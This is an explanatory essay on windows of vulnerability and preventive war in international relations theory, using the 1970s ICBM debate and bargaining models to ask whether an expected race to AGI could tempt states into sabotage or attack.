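# Expected Shifts in Power and the Race to AGI: Windows of Vulnerability, Preventive War and Sabotage

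## The question and the terms it needs

An expected shift in power is a future change in the relative strength of two states that one or both of them foresee. Writers on international relations since Thucydides have counted uneven growth among the causes of war, and several modern theories hold that governments act more on the balance of power they expect than on the current one. In recent years analysts have applied this idea to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks.

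If a government believes that a rival will reach AGI first and gain a lasting advantage from it, does it have reason to act now by racing, sabotaging the rival's work, or attacking? The answer depends little on what AI is worth to its armed forces today. A government may think current systems are close to useless in battle and still fear the ones it expects in five years. Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask nearly the same question in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND. They ask whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals.

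### Relative power, windows and kinds of attack

Relative power is a state's ability to win a war or get its way against a particular rival, compared with that rival's ability. A state can grow stronger every year and still lose relative power if its rival grows stronger faster.

Suppose two states, Arvany and Belmor, are quarrelling over a strait. Arvany has 60 warships and launches two a year. Belmor has 40 and has just opened shipyards that will launch twelve a year. In two years the fleets will be equal, at 64 ships each, and in five Belmor will have 100 ships to Arvany's 70. For Arvany, the next two years are a window of opportunity, a period in which a state holds an advantage that it expects to lose. If it means to settle the dispute by force or threat, it will not be so well placed again. For Belmor, the same two years are a window of vulnerability, a period in which a state is, or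 expects to be, dangerously weaker than a rival. It may do best to avoid any confrontation until its new ships are afloat. After that the positions reverse, so Arvany can already expect a window of vulnerability of its own. These windows result from the different rates of shipbuilding, and would exist even if neither government wished the other harm.

If Arvany attacked this year to burn the shipyards, the attack would be preventive. A preventive attack uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. If Belmor's fleet were loading ammunition for an assault the next morning and Arvany fired first, the attack would be preemptive, because Arvany would believe that its rival was about to strike. Unlike a preemptive attacker, which thinks that war is hours or days away whatever it does, a preventive attacker gives up what might have been years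 of peace because of a forecast. Most lawyers consider preventive war illegal without the approval of the United Nations Security Council, which gives governments a motive to describe preventive attacks as preemptive. The administration of George W. Bush presented the invasion of Iraq in 2003 as preemptive, though its case rested largely on weapons that Iraq might one day use.

### The American "window of vulnerability"

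The term "window of vulnerability" became famous through an argument about nuclear missiles. In the 1970s the United States kept its long-range nuclear weapons on intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos, on submarine missiles, and on bombers. The Soviet Union relied more heavily on ICBMs, and from 1974 it deployed new ones that carried several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008), the American ICBM force held about 2,200 warheads by the middle of the decade, while the Soviet Union was adding about 500 a year to its own. The highest American projection, made in 1974, was that the Soviet Union would have 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s.

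Putting multiple warheads on each missile let an attacker threaten more missiles than it fired. If an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo, it must fire two single-warhead missiles to destroy one missile, but one missile with ten warheads can threaten five silos. By the late 1970s, American analysts commonly assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of the ICBMs in American silos by firing as few as 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles are enough to send two warheads at every silo.

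American submarines and bombers would have survived such a strike in large numbers, and American intelligence estimated that the surviving forces could destroy more than 70 percent of Soviet economic value. Those alarmed by the threat argued that losing its ICBMs would leave the United States unable to attack Soviet silos. A president could then retaliate only against Soviet cities, and the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. The president might therefore not retaliate at all, and Soviet leaders who expected this could press harder in disputes elsewhere without firing a missile. The window would open in the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union was due to have missiles accurate enough to hit silos, and close in the mid to late 1980s, when the United States planned to field comparable missiles.

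The success of a Soviet strike therefore depended on accuracy, which engineers measure as the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. Von Hippel (2024), in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, describes how the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of leading American nuclear hawks founded in 1976, rejected the intelligence agencies' figure and pressed for an independent review. This led to "Team B", a panel of outside experts whose assessment leaned towards the worst case and pushed later official estimates in the same direction. The agencies had put the radius at about 470 metres for the missiles of 1974. After Team B they lowered it to about 400 metres, and then estimated 220 to 280 metres for the improved versions that the Soviet Union began testing in October 1977. On those assumptions, an official estimate in 1981 put the success rate of a Soviet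 strike with two warheads per silo at 75 to 80 percent, rising to about 90 percent by the mid-1980s.

Ronald Reagan used the phrase as president on 2 October 1981. "A window of vulnerability is opening," he told reporters as he announced 100 B-1 bombers, a more accurate submarine missile and the completion of a large new ICBM, the MX. According to the Reagan Library transcript (1981), a reporter asked exactly when the window was, since one official had suggested it was already open and another had mentioned 1984 or 1987. Reagan replied that the country was already in it in some areas, citing the conventional forces facing NATO and the balance at sea. He did not mention the silos. He planned to put the first MX missiles in existing silos, whose location the Soviet Union presumably knew, and said that hardening them would at least narrow the window. TIME's *Closing a Window, Slowly* reported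 serious doubts about whether he had succeeded.

The alarm subsided in 1983, although no one had shown that the silos were safe. In January Reagan had asked a bipartisan panel under the retired general Brent Scowcroft to decide where to base the MX missile. In its April report, the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) granted that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of its ICBM force, but it objected to judging the silos in isolation. To hit silos and bomber bases at the same moment, the Soviet Union would have to launch its ICBMs first, because they took longer to arrive, and American bombers on alert would take off on that warning. If it launched everything at once, submarine missiles would strike the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before the ICBMs reached the silos, and it could not count on the United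 States to leave its own ICBMs in the ground in the meantime. Under either plan, the American submarines at sea would survive. The commission recommended placing 100 MX missiles in existing silos and designing a small single-warhead missile, which would be a less attractive target, for the 1990s.

Reagan endorsed the recommendations on 19 April, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1983) reported. Some critics objected, including the Heritage Foundation, whose *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* argued that the commission was wrong to think the MX's survival did not justify a political fight over safer basing. But the window of vulnerability was no longer central to the debate, and Podvig credits the commission with settling the issue.

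Evidence on whether the window had ever existed came much later, from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet adviser on the defence industry. Podvig found in them that the improved missiles were accurate to about 350 to 400 metres, much worse than the American estimate. Missiles accurate to 220 metres entered service only in 1988, and he calculates that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. American analysts also predicted about 10,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by 1988, while Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500 from the early 1980s. Podvig concedes that intentions are harder to judge, but the documents suggest that the Soviets wanted a force that could survive an attack and strike back. He attributes the scale of the programme mainly to the inertia of the Soviet arms industry, though he does not call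 the programme benign.

American missiles did become that accurate. Von Hippel notes that the MX, deployed in 1986, and the Trident II submarine missile, deployed in 1990, opened a window of vulnerability for Soviet and Chinese silos, and that both countries responded by putting a good part of their ICBMs on mobile launchers.

### AGI and the two powers at the front

The forecast now in dispute concerns AGI, which some define more demandingly than others. Burdette and Demelash require human-level performance or better across a broad spectrum of tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require AI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and Rendall and his co-authors suggest it could be as far ahead of people as people are of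 frogs. Many people who worry about a race expect superintelligence to follow AGI soon, because AI systems could take over the work of improving AI.

The first state to reach AGI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is the lasting ability to secure the outcomes it wants against all others. Under an ordinary military lead, Arvany could hope to outbuild Belmor again some day, but a state facing a decisive strategic advantage could not expect another chance to catch up.

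The United States and China are at the forefront of AI development. In a race to AGI, the leader is the state expected to reach AGI first, and the laggard is the state expected to reach it later. Donald Trump insists that the United States is ahead of China and will stay ahead. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so an attack by either on the other would risk nuclear war. They are also at odds over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

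The question became pressing in 2025 and 2026, partly because expected dates for AGI had moved closer. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%, whereas Rendall and colleagues observe that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few maintain that it is already here. AI agents that write code had also taken on a crucial part of AI engineering, which made self-reinforcing progress look less hypothetical. American politics had shifted too. In late 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 newspapers were quoting the president's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Strategists began to write openly about force, among them the proponents of Mutual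 Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a scheme in which rivals would answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage. However, Rendall and colleagues find little sign in what Chinese officials say or do in public that China sees itself as racing, and they count the American decision to let some powerful Nvidia chips go to China as evidence that Washington has not consistently raced either.

### From a forecast to a choice

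A prediction about technology gives a government a reason to use force only after several steps. First, the government comes to believe that a rival will have AGI by some date, and sooner than it will itself. This forecast can have effects even if it is wrong, as the mistaken estimates of Soviet missile accuracy did.

The government must then expect a shift in relative power to follow. Even if the forecast were correct, no window would open if AGI gave little leverage over other states, or if every advanced country had it within a few months of the first. Several theorists, including the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, have tried to say which expected shifts are dangerous.

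Even a large expected shift in power would be tolerable if the rising state could credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, because the two states could then make a lasting settlement. Distrust of later promises is therefore a separate step in the argument. Political scientists trace it to a commitment problem, in which a state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now to keep a bargain then. Sincere assurances may not help much. In Podvig's account, Soviet denials that the missile programme aimed at military advantage had almost no effect on the American debate.

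A government that fears a shift in power can speed up its own programme, hold back its rival's with export controls or sabotage, or attack. It can also try to make the shift smaller, slower or easier to live with, through agreements or through defences that would hold even against a stronger rival. In 1981 the United States expected a dangerous few years and chose to build weapons. Whatever one government chooses, the other will revise its own forecast, which may lead it to fear a shift and respond in turn.

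## Why a state that expects to weaken may prefer war now

Even if Arvany is certain that Belmor's shipyards will leave it outgunned in five years, it may still have no good reason to attack. Both countries would lose ships, sailors and trade in a war. If both governments can roughly predict how the war would end, they could agree to those terms now and avoid those losses. Political scientists call this the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a failure to reach a deal that both sides would have preferred.

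### Why a deal should exist

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the idea with two people who can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they do not agree, each can pay $20 for an even chance of taking the whole sum. That gamble is worth $30 to each ($50 on average, less the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The same reasoning applies to the strait. Suppose the strait is worth 1, Arvany would win a war with probability p, and war would cost Arvany cA and Belmor cB, in the same units. War is then worth p − cA to Arvany and 1 − p − cB to Belmor, so both prefer peace whenever Arvany's share is between p − cA and p + cB. If Arvany would win with probability 0.8 and war would cost each side 0.15, both prefer any share between 0.65 and 0.95 to war. Higher costs widen this range.

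To get this result, Fearon assumes only that there is a true probability that one side would win, that neither government likes to gamble (he suggests Hitler as a possible exception), and that the two sides can divide the prize. The last assumption matters less than it seems. A throne can't be divided, but Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that two claimants would both rather draw lots for it, at the odds a war would give them, than fight at the same odds and suffer the losses of war too. The difficulty is that the loser of the draw may refuse to give up the throne.

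To explain a war, one therefore has to show why the two sides failed to reach any deal in the range, not only that a government expected to gain from fighting or expected to decline. Fearon finds two convincing reasons. The first is private information. Each government knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and each has a motive to exaggerate them, so one side may offer too little and get a war. The second is the commitment problem, in which at least one side would have reason to break the deal later.

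Powell thinks that scholars have relied too much on uncertainty to explain war. In 1938 British officials did not know how far Hitler's ambitions went, and they made concessions that they hoped would satisfy him. By late August 1939 they knew much more, and this had brought Britain closer to war. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east. Powell therefore asks whether two rational governments that know everything about each other's strength and aims might still fight.

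### Two periods and one war

A state that expects to weaken may prefer war now if power shifts quickly enough, and a two-period model shows why. In the model, the strait is worth 1 in each period, and a war now settles who holds it in both. Arvany would win with probability pH if it fought now and with a lower probability pL if it fought later. A war now is therefore worth 2pH − cA to Arvany, where cA is its losses from the war, which it suffers only once.

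Now suppose Arvany waits. In the second period there is no future left to worry about, so the two sides face the simple bargain described above. Let Arvany make the final offer, which Belmor can accept or reject by fighting. War would give Belmor 1 − pL − cB, so Arvany must leave it that much and can keep the rest, which is pL + cB. In the first period Belmor can pay for peace with concessions, but it cannot concede more than the whole strait, which is worth 1. The best peace that Arvany can count on is therefore worth 1 + pL + cB. Arvany does better by attacking when 2pH − cA is greater than that, or, with the terms rearranged, when

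2pH − pL − (cA + cB) > 1

The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Case | pH | pL | Cost of war to each side | War now, for Arvany | Best peace, for Arvany | Arvany's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, cheap war | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1.45 | 1.35 | Attack |
| Smaller shift, cheap war | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.45 | 1.65 | Keep the peace |
| Large shift, costly war | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.70 | Keep the peace |

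The war in the first case is bad for both countries. Belmor can expect only 0.25 from it, whereas the best peace for Arvany would still have left Belmor 0.65. Belmor would accept less than 0.65 to avoid being attacked. Suppose it offered Arvany the whole strait now and 0.55 of it later. Arvany would get 1.55 and Belmor 0.45, and both would be better off than if they fought. But once its new ships were afloat, Belmor could get 0.65 by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep its promise. Arvany can foresee this. In the words of Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, both states know that such a guarantee would be "worthless once the rising state achieves a dominant position".

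The result depends on who makes the final offer. Letting Arvany make it favors peace, because Arvany then keeps everything that the second period's deal saves by avoiding war. If Belmor made the final offer, it would need to leave Arvany no more than Arvany could get by fighting or by conceding the strait, so Arvany would attack in all three cases.

### How large and how fast the shift must be

Powell states the condition for war more generally. At any moment each side can "lock in" a payoff by fighting. In the first case Belmor can lock in 0.25 now and 0.65 in the second period, an increase of 0.4. War would reduce the two sides' combined payoff by 0.3, which is the most they can save by making a deal. War follows when the payoff the rising state can lock in grows from one period to the next by more than this saving. This is the inequality above with its terms rearranged.

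Speed matters because the condition applies to one period at a time. If Belmor's fleet grew slowly, Belmor could compensate Arvany for each small loss of strength as it happened. When the whole shift arrives at once, Arvany needs more compensation than Belmor can hand over beforehand, and Arvany cannot trust Belmor to provide the rest afterwards.

Fearon's own version has no last period. The rising state makes a demand in every period, and the declining state accepts it or fights. The rising state's chance of winning is p1 in the first period and p2 in every later one, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much both sides care about the next period compared with the current one. The declining state attacks when

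δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

If both sides are patient, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is almost zero, so even a modest shift leads to war. This is partly because in Fearon's model war does its damage once, while the winner keeps the prize for ever. Powell assumes that war also destroys a fraction d of the prize in every later period, and that the declining state makes the offers. With very patient states, war follows when the rising state's chance of winning goes up by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half, the rise would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. On Powell's assumptions, two governments that both expected a war to be that destructive would not fight over any shift in power.

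Powell finds the same mechanism behind two other commitment problems that Fearon describes. One comes from the advantage of striking first. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, although each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. If striking first improves a state's odds enough, a government that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

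The other problem arises when the object in dispute is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. A main reason for the refusal was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more.

A state may also prefer war when no shift is coming, if deterring its rival is expensive. It has to pay for deterrence every year, and a successful war would end the expense. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower considered what it would mean to stay far enough ahead of the Soviet Union to deter it indefinitely. Eisenhower feared that "the cost would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorial government.

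### The peace that the declining state fears

In the first case in the table, Arvany attacks although Belmor would never have attacked it. If Arvany had waited, the two countries would have reached a peaceful settlement in the second period that gave Belmor 0.65 of the strait, and Arvany goes to war to avoid that settlement. Fearon emphasises this because in the usual account of preventive war the declining state fears a later attack, whereas in his model it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger. Arvany would therefore have the same reasons to attack even if Belmor abandoned any plans to invade it.

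Fearon gives the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Iraq had occupied Kuwait, but it would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia. In Fearon's account, the United States and its allies fought to prevent Iraq from controlling so much oil that it could drive a hard bargain with countries that needed it.

Fearon's longer example is 1914, when the growth of Russian military power alarmed German leaders. Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, since war would still have been damaging for it. But a stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans, and leaders in Vienna and Berlin feared that this would destabilise the Austro-Hungarian empire from within. Russia could in principle have promised to hold back there, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once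 Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a somewhat more aggressive policy, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one whatever it had intended earlier. He concludes that the fear of decline made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would give way.

The rising state has some reason to limit its own growth, because it also wants to avoid war. In the first case, Arvany attacks because its chance of winning will fall to 0.2. If Belmor could reliably cancel enough ships to keep that chance above 0.3, Arvany would prefer peace, and Belmor would still end up with about 0.55, more than double what it could expect from war. Fearon sees something like this in the European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to allow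 its rivals matching gains. It is difficult, however, to find a limit that the rising state cannot lift later. Unless its shipyards were gone, Belmor could break a promise to build fewer ships, just as it could break a promise to share the strait.

### Shifts that are uncertain or hidden

Now suppose that neither government knows whether Belmor's shipbuilding programme will succeed. If it fails, Arvany's chance of winning stays at 0.8, and Arvany can secure 0.95 of the strait in the second period. If it succeeds, Arvany can secure only 0.35. Let q be the probability that Arvany assigns to success. If Belmor concedes the whole strait in the first period, peace is worth 1.95 − 0.6q to Arvany. War is still worth 1.45, so Arvany attacks only if q is above about 0.83.

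If Belmor conceded less, Arvany would attack at a lower probability. With a concession of only 0.8 of the strait in the first period, Arvany would attack at any probability above 0.5. Concessions now can therefore make up for a good deal of suspicion about the future, but not for near certainty.

A government worried about AGI faces several separate uncertainties. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a rival of the United States might doubt that AI could give any country a decisive strategic advantage, and might also doubt that the United States was on track to get one. Two small doubts could together be enough to prevent an attack. If the rival gave the first claim a probability of 0.9, and the second 0.9 if the first were true, it would consider the shift 81 percent likely, which is slightly too low for it to attack in the example above. The example's payoffs are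 invented, however, and a rival that expected to lose much more than Arvany does would attack at a lower probability.

Fearon and Powell both treat the shift in power as something that simply happens, as it might if one economy grew faster than another. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that governments choose to make, such as nuclear weapons programmes. They find that peace prevails if the other side can see the investment clearly, because the threat of preventive war deters a state from investing enough to provoke one. If the other side might not see it, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its new strength as an accomplished fact.

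The first case illustrates the temptation if Belmor can choose whether to build its ships, and can build them at no cost. If it does not build, Arvany's odds stay at 0.8, and Belmor can buy peace by conceding half the strait in the first period. Belmor then gets 0.55 over the two periods. If it builds and Arvany notices in time, Arvany attacks and Belmor gets 0.25. If it builds and Arvany does not notice, Belmor keeps half the strait now and takes 0.65 later, for a total of 1.15. Belmor will therefore not build if it expects Arvany to notice in time, but will be tempted to build if it does not.

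Arvany knows this too, so it is not fully reassured when it sees no sign of shipbuilding, and it may attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro conclude that preventive wars can begin without conclusive evidence that the target is arming, and that some will be mistakes. They also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely a state is to launch them against countries that are not arming. Effective attacks deter most countries from arming, so a larger share of the countries under suspicion are not arming. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

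*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger. If Debs and Monteiro are right, the two explanations are hard to separate, because AI development is also an investment that governments and companies choose to make, and whether the commitment problem leads to war may depend on how much of that investment a rival can observe.

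### What the model leaves out

Arvany's estimates can be wrong. If it believed that its chance of winning would fall to 0.2 when the true figure was 0.4, it would attack for a payoff of 1.45 and give up a peace worth 1.55. The American forecasts of Soviet missile accuracy were wrong in the same direction. Fearon suspects that irrationality and limited reasoning explain more disagreements about relative strength than secret information does. If secret information were the main cause, leaders who met unexpected resistance in a crisis should lower their estimate of their own chance of winning. He knows of no clear case of this, although leaders often revised their view of how willing the other side was to fight.

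The model also leaves out domestic politics. It treats each country as a single decision-maker that bears the losses from its wars, but leaders may benefit from a war while soldiers and taxpayers suffer the losses. Powell adds two rival factions to one of the countries and shows that the faction in power may reject a good settlement if winning a war would improve its chances of staying in office. The opposition might offer to share power after a peaceful settlement, but it could not commit itself to doing so. This commitment problem within a country can cause a war that neither country would have wanted if both had been united.

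The model also cannot predict when a particular war will break out. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why an individual war began is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon concedes part of this. Governments can never fully bind themselves, in peaceful years or violent ones, so an explanation has to look at factors that vary, such as the size of the shift in power and the cost of fighting.

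The model assumes that one war settles both periods. For a government considering a preventive attack, its most important omission may be that the attack might not work. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the standard theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem, unless the war destroys one of the two states. Belmor, for example, might lose the war, give up the strait for a few years, and rebuild its shipyards.

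Suppose, in the first case, that a war settles the first period but stops Belmor's growth only with probability s. If the growth continues, Arvany gets only 0.35 by bargaining in the second period. War is then worth 1 + 0.45s to Arvany, which is more than the best peace of 1.35 only if s is above about 0.78. Arvany would therefore have to be fairly sure both that Belmor's rise was coming and that an attack would end it. If an attack only delayed the rise, Arvany would suffer the full losses of a war and face the same problem a few years later with a more hostile neighbour.

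## How Van Evera, Copeland and Organski explain wars over shifting power

In the bargaining model, Arvany attacks because its chance of winning is about to fall. The model does not consider whether Arvany is the strongest country in the world, whether other powers are watching, or whether Belmor resents its place. Political scientists who started from the history of great-power wars think these things matter, but they disagree about which side starts the war. Stephen Van Evera and Dale Copeland expect the declining state to start it, whereas A. F. K. Organski, who founded the study of power transitions in the 1950s, expected the rising state to.

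### Van Evera: what windows do

In *Causes of War*, Van Evera (1999) argues that war is more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply. The resulting window can last for years, if one economy outgrows another, or for weeks, if one army mobilises faster than another. It can also come from diplomacy, when a state briefly has more allies than usual.

Van Evera traces seven effects of windows, of which preventive attack is the best known. A declining state may also take more risks in diplomacy, because a war it does not want looks less terrible when the alternative is decline. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought that Germany's advantage was too small to justify choosing war with Russia, France and Britain, but large enough to justify risking one to crush Serbia. Leaders in this position can persuade themselves that a crisis is a useful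 test, because a rival that fights now would have fought later anyway, and they would rather find out while they are strong.

Van Evera thinks that windows raise the risk of war, even though a rising state has as much reason to delay war as a declining state has to start one, because windows also make disputes harder to settle. One reason is the commitment problem. Arab leaders in Palestine in the 1930s, for example, feared that the Zionists would break any accord once Jewish numbers and power had grown. Rising states also hide their grievances, since airing them might provoke an attack, so their rivals cannot address the grievances or prepare for them. In May 1933 Hitler declared that his one great task was to secure peace in the world, and Britain and France were slow to rearm.

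A rising state that expects a preventive attack may also strike first. In 1914 Russia mobilised early, partly because its leaders knew that Germany was considering war before Russia finished its armaments programme in 1917. A declining state hurries its diplomacy or breaks it off. In 1812 the United States went to war with Britain partly because Napoleon was keeping British forces busy, just as Britain was about to concede the main American demand. The American government had more time in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. For the first three days most of Kennedy's advisers found the case for bombing the Soviet missiles compelling, and they worked out the naval quarantine that he chose instead only on the fourth.

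The last effect comes after the shift, when the risen state expects privileges to match its new strength and the declined state refuses to grant them, fearing that one concession will lead to another.

In a fait accompli, a state seizes what is in dispute and leaves its rival to accept the loss or fight. Van Evera discusses this tactic mainly under a separate hypothesis, that war is more likely when conquest is easy. When conquest looks easy, the tactic is more tempting and windows are larger. Arvany now has 1.5 warships for each of Belmor's, but in five years Belmor will have about 1.4 for each of Arvany's. If an attacker needed a ratio of 1.3 to 1 to take the strait, Arvany could seize it now but would be in danger of losing it in five years. If an attacker needed 3 to 1, neither country could take it from the other at either date, so the shift would open no window.

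Van Evera attributes nine major wars since 1756, at least arguably, to windows or to false beliefs about them, and he thinks the false beliefs caused most of the harm. In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, his notes for a 2018 course at MIT, he calls windows "common in perception, rare in reality". He judges that Germany's window in 1914 was unreal, and that Japan's in 1941 was large but still too small to make an attack worthwhile. His examples of preventive wars that were worthwhile for the attacker are Japan's against Russia in 1904, Israel's in 1967 and the American war against Iraq in 1991. He attributes the errors to armed forces that gain money and independence when the public believes in windows, to flattering national myths, and to governments that punish people who question their policies.

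The evidence for all this is uneven. Van Evera judges windows largely by how the wars turned out, but a government can lose a gamble that was reasonable at the time. He also did not test directly whether wars are more frequent when windows are larger, because collecting the data would have been a massive effort. Instead, he tested whether Japanese, German and American leaders who believed in windows behaved as he expected and justified their policies by pointing to them. They mostly did, which is better evidence for his account of how windows affect governments than for any estimate of how many wars windows cause.

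### Copeland: the strongest state, once it expects to decline

Copeland (2000), in *The Origins of Major War*, explains only wars that threaten a whole system of great powers. He argues that a dominant military power that expects to decline is the state most likely to start one. He assumes that leaders are rational, want security, and cannot be sure what other states will want in the future. As in Fearon's model, a declining state may therefore attack a rival that means it no harm.

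Copeland thinks major war becomes more likely when leaders see their state's decline as both deep and inevitable. In his account, whether they see it that way depends on how their state compares with its rival in military power, economic power and potential power, meaning resources such as population and territory that a state has yet to turn into output. Suppose Arvany has the better fleet. If it also has the larger economy, it can respond to Belmor's new shipyards by building more ships. If Belmor has the larger economy and three times the people, Arvany can delay being overtaken but has little hope of preventing it.

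Copeland expects major war in a multipolar system, which has three or more great powers, only if the declining state has a significant military lead. In a bipolar system, which has two, the declining state may attack when it is merely equal, and sometimes even when it is weaker. In *Preventive War* (2011), the political scientist Jack Levy draws two reasons for this difference from Copeland's work. A declining state among several powers has a better chance of finding allies against the rising state later, so it has less need to fight now. It also has more to fear from heavy losses, even if it wins, because they could leave it weaker than the powers that stayed out of the war. Suppose Arvany lost 30 of its 60 ships while destroying Belmor's fleet. If no other country had a navy of any size, Arvany would still have the largest navy. If three others had 50 ships each, all three would now have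 larger navies than Arvany.

Copeland does not expect leaders to go straight to war. According to notes on his book at adambrown.info, he ranks a declining state's options from soft to hard: reassuring the rival, doing nothing, deterring or containing it, starting a crisis, and starting a war. The choice depends on whether a hard line could stop the decline, how much it would raise the risk of an unintended major war, and how likely the rival is to attack later if it keeps rising.

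An example with invented numbers shows how these weigh against one another. Suppose Arvany's government cares only about the country's survival, and Arvany would have a 70 percent chance of surviving a war now. If Belmor completes its rise, there is a 50 percent chance that it will attack later, and Arvany would have only a 20 percent chance of surviving that attack. Arvany could also blockade the shipyards. The blockade has a 10 percent chance of setting off an accidental war, which Arvany would again have a 70 percent chance of surviving. If the blockade does not start a war, it has a 50 percent chance of stopping Belmor's rise.

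| Situation | Survival if Arvany does nothing | Survival with a blockade | Survival with war now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 60% | 79% | 70% | Blockade |
| Blockade stops the rise only one time in ten | 60% | 65% | 70% | War |
| Chance of a later attack by Belmor is only one in twenty | 96% | 95% | 70% | Do nothing |

In the first case, Arvany accepts a one-in-ten chance of a war it does not want because doing nothing is more dangerous. It chooses war only when it thinks the blockade is very unlikely to work. Copeland says that in every key crisis of the early Cold War, the state that foresaw its decline began the dangerous period.

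Copeland and Van Evera agree that decline is dangerous, but they disagree about how mistaken the leaders are. If Van Evera is right, better information about the balance of power would prevent many wars. In Copeland's theory, a declining state can read the trend correctly and still attack. They also disagree about whether a much weaker state will attack when there are several great powers. Japan in 1941, one of Van Evera's clearest cases of a state going to war because a window was closing, attacked a country with ten times its industrial power.

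### Organski and Kugler: the dissatisfied challenger

In *World Politics* (1958), Organski argued that the world is safest when one country is far stronger than any other, and most dangerous when a dissatisfied challenger comes close to matching it. He rejected the old idea that an even balance of power keeps the peace. In Copeland's summary of this view, which he also finds in Robert Gilpin's work, the leading state maintains the existing order out of self-interest, and the challenger fights for the status and rewards that the order denies it.

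The American Interest (2018) describes how a dissatisfied state that is gaining power defines its interests more broadly, so that constraints it once tolerated come to seem intolerable. The leading state resists the challenger's demands. The challenger has to put up with this while it is much weaker, until it grows so strong that the leading state can no longer hold out. The danger of war is greatest in between, when both sides can hope to win.

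A rising state content with the existing order has no such reason to fight. The United States overtook Britain around the end of the nineteenth century without a war between them, and power-transition theorists usually say this was because Americans had little quarrel with the order Britain led.

Organski at first expected the challenger to attack before it had caught up. He and Jacek Kugler tested this in *The War Ledger* (1980) and found that the two world wars came after Germany had overtaken Britain, but before the German coalition had overtaken the British-led one. Later versions of the theory therefore cover parity between alliances as well as between individual countries.

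Copeland objects that a state has no reason to attack while it is still rising, because it could win more easily and with smaller losses by waiting. Belmor has the same reason to wait in the two-period example. Even a challenger that wants prestige more than security has this reason to wait, since a stronger state can win more prestige too. Copeland adds that in both world wars Germany's leaders waited to attack until they saw their country declining, and that a declining great power brought on each of the seven other major wars he counts before 1900.

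A rising state may have reasons to fight early instead of waiting, though each changes Organski's theory somewhat. If it bitterly resents the present order, waiting means living under that order for longer. It may also fight early because it expects a preventive attack, as Van Evera says of Russia in 1914. In his 2018 course notes he allows, following Gilpin, that windows may make rising states more aggressive too, because they believe that greater power entitles them to higher status. Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, accepts that a rapid rise may increase the challenger's incentive to fight, but thinks the narrowing gap has a greater effect on the stronger state.

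### Levy on the motive, Beckley on powers that have peaked

Levy treats prevention as a motive that can contribute to a war rather than as a kind of war. He proposes that the strength of this motive depends on how fast leaders expect their military power to decline, how far behind they expect to end up, how likely they think a later war is, and whether they could win now with acceptable losses. The leaders' attitude to risk, their political security at home and the influence of the armed forces also matter.

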